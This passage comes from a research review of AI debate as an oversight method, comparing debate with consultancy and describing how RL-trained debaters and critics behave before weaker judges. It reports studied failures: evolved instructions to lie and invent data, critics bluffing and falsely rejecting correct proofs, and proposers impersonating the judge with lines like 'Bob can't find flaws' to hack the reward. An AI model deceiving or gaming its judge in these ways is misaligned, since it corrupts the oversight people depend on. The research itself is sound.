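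Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before this training and 50% after it, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points for both true arguments (from 54% to 68%) and false ones (from 18% to 32%). Sceptics predict this outcome when a model has no opponent.

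### How much the opponent's replies matter

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides, compares them directly and sees each side answer the other. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues added two forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer separately, and the researchers average its two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

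The table shows judge accuracy averaged over training. A question counts as easy if the debater would have chosen the correct answer before preference training, which was true of 66% of questions.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

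Debate has a 9-point advantage over single consultancy. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for another 3. Everything else that distinguishes debate accounts for the remaining 2, which come almost entirely from the hard questions.

Even those 2 points may not come from the replies. The researchers trained another set of models for debates with a single speech per side, which leaves no chance to reply, and judges were as accurate on these as on the two-speech debates. At the moment of judging, a one-speech debate is identical to double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the models were trained. Judges started out equally accurate in both formats, but throughout the second half of training they were more accurate with the debate-trained models, and the difference was significant at every point but the last. An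 opponent therefore seems to have helped by changing what the model learned to say, perhaps because an empty assertion looks weak beside a well-supported case.

Other experiments also found little benefit from replies. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change in accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues got their best results with model judges after one or two rounds. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on an opponent pointing out the flaw in a false argument. The results with human judges are less clear. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates people misjudged, the correct debater had not responded adequately to its opponent, so better replies might have changed some of those verdicts.

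### Better arguments or more evidence

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than it did at the start of preference training. This could explain the 4-point gain, because a judge that sees more of the story can answer more questions about it, whatever the debaters say about the quotes.

Several results support this explanation. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotes, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes helped the wrong side. Stronger debaters also tended to use more verified quotes, and 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. In two-thirds of the debates that people misjudged, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotes poorly. In Radhakrishnan's experiment,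 judge accuracy did not clearly improve with debater strength, and the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

A defender of debate can reply that debate is meant to bring out the evidence. The debater was not directly rewarded for quoting, but learned to do it because quotes won debates. The consultant, which had a similar reward but no opponent, ended up using 70% fewer quoted words, though this result was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. More quotes also favor the correct answer if the story supports it better than the wrong one.

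The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same models. The win rates it gave the debaters at different stages of training correlated at 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit the original judge's habits. But both judges came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the correlation doesn't show whether their verdicts were right.

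Training probably taught the debater to show the judge more of the story, which favoured the truth because a program had verified the quotes. This benefit is real, but it depends partly on that program. Khan and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right. To find out whether the arguments themselves improved, researchers could give the early and late debaters the same allowance of quoted words. Any gain that disappeared would have come from the quantity of evidence, and any that remained from choosing better quotes or explaining them better.

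### Rewarding persuasion or truth

In the experiments so far, researchers made debaters more persuasive and checked what happened to accuracy. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared this with optimising for accuracy directly. They left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions that told a debater how to argue. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of twenty generations, the instructions competed in debates about QuALITY stories, the worse half dropped out, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. (In one family, kept as a control, the better half dropped out.)

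The persuasion objective rewarded an instruction for winning, while the truth objective rewarded a team of two instructions when the judge chose the correct answer. Reedi and colleagues compared accuracy on the questions used during evolution with accuracy on new ones. In 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, accuracy on new questions relative to the evolution questions was better under the persuasion objective, by as much as 13.94 percentage points.

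That largest difference comes from a 7-billion-parameter model with only three questions, so few that the truth objective can reward instructions that happen to suit those three stories. With 100 questions, the same model's gap was close to zero under both objectives, and for a 32-billion-parameter model the truth objective did slightly better. A method can also have a small gap and low accuracy. One that scores 60% on both old and new questions has no gap, but it is worse than one that scores 80% on old questions and 70% on new ones. The researchers report a less dramatic but more useful result, that persuasion often matched or exceeded the truth objective on new questions.

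In one setting, an instruction's rating had a correlation of 0.89 with its accuracy on new questions. This fits the earlier finding that better debaters help the judge, but including the control family of deliberately poor instructions probably strengthened the correlation.

Reedi and colleagues, however, describe an example run in which logical strategies led for most of the evolution but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive family's starting instructions included "You invent data" and "You lie", and later versions told the debater to claim unmatched expertise and broad agreement among experts. The debater's and judge's instructions did not mention verified quotes, so the judge had little protection against invented evidence. The researchers conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

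### Whether lying is harder

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with assigned sides test something slightly different, because a model may believe the wrong answer it has to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked at whether models argue better for what they believe.

They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which no model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arguing both for and against their earlier answers. All four had higher ratings when they argued for their earlier answers. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the model's own view, it rated those that went against that view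 as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence for positions they did not hold.

The first result seems to support the assumption behind debate, as Carro and colleagues say, but the judge's own views could also explain it. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever model was defending it, so it evidently had strong views. If it tended to share the debaters' views, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they argued no better. That would also explain how their arguments could look worse individually and still win. The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether the judge was right.

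When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the model often chose to defend the position the judge would like. Without that description, it rarely argued against its own view. If a model chooses its own answer during training, agreeing with the judge may be an easier way to win than being right.

The hard questions in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues roughly separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the debater believing it. The debater would have answered these questions wrongly, so the side defending the correct answer was arguing against the model's own choice. The judge still picked the correct answer 65.7% of the time, well above chance, compared with 82.5% when the model's own choice was correct. The drop may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the model's beliefs, and a single choice is a crude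 measure of belief. Still, the result suggests that the correct side keeps some advantage even when the debater would not have picked it, at least when the story contains evidence the judge can trust.

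## Does reinforcement learning on debates improve answers or exploit the judge?

The debaters in the previous section mostly had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. In 2026, researchers began training a proposer that chooses its own answer and a critic that attacks it, with a weaker judge's verdict as the reward. In the two main experiments, this kind of debate produced more accurate answers than training without a critic. But in one the judge became much less reliable during training, and in the other it stayed reliable only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

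### Better answers and worse verdicts

One of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, used competition maths problems. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B models, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter version of the debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the judge's verdict without a critic (consultancy) and another on whether its answer matched the answer key.

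Answer accuracy rose in every run. It ended lowest with consultancy and highest with answer matching, with both versions of debate in between, as the researchers had expected. But after about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. It had also learned to agree in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn.

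The reversal works because the critic speaks last. The proposer can answer an objection raised in the first critique, but it cannot reply to an accusation made in the final turn, which the judge reads just before deciding. The critic also faced no penalty for false accusations, and it earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The researchers suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They had not yet tested either remedy.

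A stronger judge slowed the problem. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, but it too rejected more correct answers as training went on. With this judge, the accuracy curves for the different kinds of training were too close together to rank.

These results come from a single random seed. The researchers also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and they did not train a proposer against a fixed critic. The evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore only suggestive. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, because the hacking appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic did it.

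### How answers can improve while the judge gets worse

To measure a judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, FP the incorrect answers it accepts and TN the incorrect answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

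Suppose a proposer answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. The table gives invented verdicts from a reliable judge, a judge the proposer has learned to fool, and a judge the critic has learned to fool.

| | Reliable judge | Fooled by the proposer | Fooled by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 63 | 68 | 28 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Incorrect, accepted (FP) | 9 | 21 | 1 |
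| Incorrect, rejected (TN) | 21 | 9 | 29 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 89 | 29 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones | 60 points | 27 points | 37 points |

For the reliable judge, the coefficient is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 1,260 / 2,058 ≈ 0.61. It falls when either player fools the judge, even though the proposer's reward rises when the proposer does the fooling and falls when the other player does.

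The last row suggests how the Qwen proposer could keep improving. As with a faulty checker, learning depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates, which can be wide even if the judge rejects most correct answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise says the judge's accuracy need not rise as long as its verdicts are informative on average.

This has a limit. The Qwen experiment compared eight answers to each problem. If the judge accepted only 5% of correct answers, it would reject all eight answers in a fully correct group about two-thirds of the time. Every answer would earn the same reward, so the proposer would learn nothing from that group.

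### Gemini with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen during training. The same model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. It could reason before writing, but the judge did not see that reasoning.

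At each step, the training procedure picked one turn of the debate, sampled several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to the end. Only the sampled turn received an update, so about half of the training went to the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
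|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer matching | 77.3% |

Debate's gain over the version without a critic, as a share of what answer matching gained, was

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the answer-matching figure comes from one run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that figure were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower.

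Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that such estimates are overconfident because they sampled several answers to each problem and treated them as independent. If a model always solves or always fails a given problem, ten attempts at each of 100 problems give no more information than one attempt at each. The comparison also pools four debate runs, which had different word limits or prompts, and three runs without a critic.

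A more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy and the Matthews coefficient fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful in practice than a two-point gain suggests.

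The transcripts show what the proposer learned when nobody opposed it. One late problem concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 through 9 to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, so it counted only the possible sets of remaining letters among the first seven and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704.

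The solution continued with praise for itself, written as if by the judge and the absent critic, whom the prompts called Bob. It included the line "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it. About 90% of solutions contained text impersonating another participant by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

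Proposers trained against a critic did not develop this habit, although they still took shortcuts. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave a formula equal to about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the proposer had relied on a case that no three positive numbers could produce. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. In theory, debate should work this way, with the critic finding a small flaw that the judge can confirm.

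Rewards can stay stable while the two players cycle through strategies without improving, a danger Irving and colleagues had raised. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Critics that take over

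The critic's behaviour in the debate about the minimum was unusual. In most runs, it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but rarely by the end. Critics instructed to attack learned the same behaviour, so the reward evidently mattered more than the instructions. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

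In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and answer accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. At 150 words, the critic still used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but accuracy held up. They conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

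In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. By that standard the trained critic was disappointing. It wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for supposedly irrefutable flaws. The 150-word limit also keeps the critic from helping the judge with some subtle errors, which take longer to explain.

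### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments agree that debate gave more accurate answers than training without an opponent and that an unrestricted critic learned to fool the judge. Their results differ on whether the judge stayed reliable in the main runs.

The word limit is the most obvious explanation, because the DeepMind critic also dominated when it had no limit. The Qwen experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, enough for several hundred words of criticism. Speaking order alone can't explain the difference, since the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs.

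Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its dataset, which they think is why the other team weakened it by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' model still had a lot to learn about both solving the problems and criticising solutions.

Easy problems may also encourage a critic to bluff. A critic that wins only when it finds a real error can win 5 debates in 100 if the proposer is right 95% of the time, compared with 30 if the proposer is right 70% of the time. On easy problems it also has few real errors to practise on. This would fit the results, but no experiment has varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The judges also differed. The DeepMind judge could reason at length and voted eight times, while the Qwen team's main judge was a small, older model that tended to be swayed by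 emotive language.

It is unclear why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind experiment but kept rising in the Qwen experiment after the critic came to dominate the debates. Perhaps the Llama judge still accepted correct answers noticeably more often than incorrect ones, while the DeepMind judge, which sided with the critic almost every time, left the proposer nothing to learn from. Acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers throughout the runs would settle this. Adding a 100-word limit to the Qwen experiment would be another easy test.

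### Weaker judges and the chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with their weakened judge, which could do little reasoning. The judge was most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. Answer accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same answer accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The weak judge's Matthews coefficient started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a less reliable judge slows the proposer's learning.

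The arguments were poor. The judge was unlikely to check the mathematics, and the critic often made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer learned to reply with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it saw both sides. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming an error. The proposer explained why the derivative was right, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

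Another set of runs started with a proposer instructed to give wrong but convincing answers. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought its peak accuracy close to that of an ordinary proposer, with or without a critic, though the judge again remained more reliable when there was a critic. With the weak judge, peak accuracy recovered even when the critic was also instructed to mislead, and that critic kept making up errors throughout training.

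Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This supports the basic premise of debate, but they acknowledge that the test is mild. A model can learn to ignore a prompt much more easily than it can lose a goal it learned in earlier training.

### Paying a critic to convince the judge of the truth

A side experiment in the same paper is the most direct test of rewarding persuasion only when it is correct. Kenton and colleagues kept a set of solutions fixed and used correctness labels to train only the critic. Its reward was the share of the judge's votes that matched the truth, so it had to support correct solutions and refute incorrect ones. The judge stayed fixed, unlike the verifier in a prover-verifier game.

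The table compares this reward with the critic's usual one, using invented votes.

| Solution | What the critic does | Votes to accept | Usual reward | Reward for the true verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supports it | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Correct | Makes up an error | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Incorrect | Shows the error | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Incorrect | Supports it | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

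The rewards differ only when the solution is correct. The usual reward then favours bluffing, whereas the label-based reward favours honesty.

The critic did learn to earn the label-based reward, but slowly. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained another critic to classify the solutions as correct or incorrect, with no judge to convince, and it learned to do so fairly accurately on new problems. The model could evidently tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the main difficulty was probably getting the judge to agree.

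Kenton and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the judge may be noisy, or it may be stubborn. Noise would hide small improvements. Suppose each vote has a 60% chance of being right after one critique and a 50% chance after another. With eight votes per critique, the better critique scores higher only 56% of the time. The two tie 18% of the time, and in the remaining cases, about a quarter, the worse critique scores higher and training reinforces it.

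If the judge rarely changes its verdict, arguments would make little difference. The judge already reaches the right verdict on many solutions without help, so the critic can gain mostly on those where the judge has already settled on the wrong one. The judge's usual instructions also include a warning that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. If that warning applied here, the judge had a reason to discount the critic's arguments.

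Debates are also hard to judge because the judge has to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. After a critic exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to learn whether the mistake changed the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which was that checking one step is easier than finding the answer.

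Honest persuasion may also be harder to learn because a refutation has to identify the particular error, while a bluff in bold capitals works much the same way on every question. Another experiment in the paper supports this. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded for matching the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward between new and training problems was smaller for a proposer rewarded by the judge. They infer that ways of fooling a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does.

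This result counts against the simplest version of the idea, because even with perfect labels in the reward, a model may learn to be right long before it learns to convince a fixed judge that it is right. But the critic was still improving, so the experiment does not show that such training fails. It also does not show how a judge that learned alongside the critic would respond. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers further on labelled solutions in every round, which may be why honest persuasion was easier to reward in their work.

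### An estimator that learned little

Theorists designed prover-estimator debate to handle arguments whose flaw nobody can find, but it has run into a more basic learning problem. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate this way on reading questions from QuALITY. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and ruled on each debate's last claim by majority vote.

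The estimator's loss was the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a guess of 0.5 always gave a loss of 0.25. In the main runs, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and never clearly improved. Training updated the prover after every fifth round, but its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

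Guan and Hou conclude that this kind of training cannot teach models the behaviour that the game's incentives favour, and they regard the mismatch as structural. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy final rulings, any of which could have prevented learning. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment is also weak evidence about where successful training would lead. The abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with so little change in the prover. The theory also prescribes rewarding the estimator for beating the prover, but Guan and Hou trained it to be well calibrated instead.

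The experiment does show that the theory's incentives can work only if the prover can already break claims into relevant parts and the estimator can already give meaningful probabilities. Guan and Hou recommend teaching these skills separately before training the two models against each other.

### Does the critic need training?

If trained critics learn to bluff, a developer might prefer to train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among sampled arguments instead of updating a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model judged every pair. Some debates also had 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total for each question to more than 52,000 texts and about $500.

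To imitate training, the researchers chose the best of n solutions by the judge's score. If a pool of N solutions is ranked from lowest to highest, the one at rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% at random. The same process applies to the critic, except that it favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The researchers could therefore strengthen either player without changing the other.

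The experiments used 28 questions in programming, formal proofs in Lean and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, all of which the model usually got wrong. Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy on the programming questions, which is judge hacking, but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no further measurable gain. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs, where extra private reasoning was more useful than debate.

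An invented example shows how a stronger critic can make no difference. Solution A is wrong, solution B is right, and the judge scores each between 0 and 1.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no critique | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Scores after three different critiques | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Average score after a critique | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Score after the most damaging critique | 0.10 | 0.60 |

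Without a critic, the proposer does best with A. An average critique is enough to put B ahead, so the strongest critique only widens B's lead. Similarly, in the team's follow-up, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

Results also varied between questions. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, mostly because they contained a numerical counterexample. In one, a program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. A weak critique tried the case of two points joined to a central one, calculated 6, and said the formula had matched by accident. A strong critique calculated 4 for the same case, declared the formula wrong, and reduced the judge's score to zero. The true value is 5, because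 the first move from the center reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. The strong critique therefore led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation.

The experiment used so few questions that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from a better critic. Selection also happens separately for each question, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one problem and uses on all the others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, without any training, critics helped only when they classified answers more accurately than the judge did alone.

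In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as critics without training them, and the results were similar to or worse than having no critic. They concluded that the proposer and critic have to train together. A proposer that faces the same critic thousands of times can learn what that critic misses, whereas a single round of selection gives it little opportunity to do so.

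### Checking what the critic alleges

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to bluff by having an external validator settle each accusation, so an unproven one earns no reward. The critic reads the proposer's response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The validator checks only that point. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. If not, the rewards are reversed, however forcefully the critic wrote.

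The design also requires fewer checks. The validator examines only one point at a time, chosen by the critic, but the proposer's best strategy is still to leave no errors, because a fully correct response passes any check. This training raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a conventional reward model, which scored whole biographies without checking them, reached 72.3%.

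Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model against a fixed critic. This model's biographies had a slightly higher share of correct facts than those of the model trained against a learning critic, 82.5% compared with 81.7%. It achieved this by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 errors per biography, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 for the other model. When the researchers replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

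On programming problems, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the proposer learned to avoid them. The learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished programs was small. On the HumanEval benchmark, the model trained against the learning critic solved 93.3% of problems and the model trained against the fixed critic solved 92.1%, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

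These results suggest that much of the trouble with trained critics comes from the judge that rewards them. When something reliable checks each accusation, further training makes the critic better at finding errors, so the proposer can't just learn to get past a fixed opponent. But the method only works for accusations that a validator can check, such as a wrong date or an input that makes a program fail. A critic still has to persuade a judge when it objects that a proof skips an important step or that a research plan rests on a weak assumption.

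## Which judges benefit from hearing an argument?

When no program can settle an objection, the reward depends on a judge. Training then works only if true arguments help the judge more than false ones mislead it. Several recent experiments vary the judge, or how it hears the arguments, without training the debaters. Some judges became more accurate after hearing a debate, some hardly changed, and some got worse.

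### Critics that know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with a consultancy baseline, using five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge from the same family. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In debate, one copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. The critic could take either side and got no reward for winning. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the discussion, then decided whether the solution was correct.

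The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1. It uses the same four counts as the Matthews coefficient: correct answers accepted (TP) and rejected (FN), and incorrect answers accepted (FP) and rejected (TN). Each kind of answer has its own F1 score:

- Correct answers: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Incorrect answers: 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, respectively, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and rejects 21 of the 30 incorrect ones has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

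Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The paper gives the range as 7 to 16 points because one gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. Scores improved mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

One of the two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others is that the critic must classify solutions more accurately than the judge does from the solution alone. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was hardly more accurate than the judge. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, so that advantage wasn't enough.

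Second, the judge has to treat criticism as a claim to check. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge has to work through the program with an empty list, not just note that the critic disagrees. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, all of which ended in the right verdict, judges in the successful pairs did their own checking at least 78% of the time, whatever the format. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

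Every pair met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers gave the same programming transcripts to a judge as large as the debater, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with debate hardly changed, but the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 because the new judge needed less help.

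### Mathematics and a harder baseline

The paper left out mathematics, partly because a correct final answer can hide a step that nobody checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added three pairs on competition maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post they rewrote in June. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in all eight cases.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
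|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
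| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The paper's count of three gains in five cases therefore becomes five in eight, and both new gains are in maths. The table shows three cases without a gain (the two earlier ones and the smallest maths judge), although one sentence in the post mentions only two.

The maths results look weaker when compared with the first column. All three maths judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought accuracy back to the solution-alone level, and the smallest judge did better with the solution alone than with debate. Against this harder baseline, debate had a clear advantage in four of the eight cases.

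A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject equally often. The concern is reasonable. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied with results for balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, which is 50% for any random judge. The same five cases still showed gains of 6 to 14 points.

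The judges may still have relied on the critic too much. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was often just agreeing with the critic.

In the paper's three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer could have got nearly as good labels by asking the critic directly. The judge is worth having only if the critic might mislead it, and a reward for winning would give the critic a reason to do so. These experiments show that some weak judges can use sincere criticism, but they don't test whether those judges can resist bluffing.

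### People with right and wrong beliefs

As Carro and colleagues recount, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help human judges answer hard questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text hidden from the judges, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

Human judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that they may give those beliefs too much weight, or defer to a system they think knows more. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with differing views about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were 70.1% accurate, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

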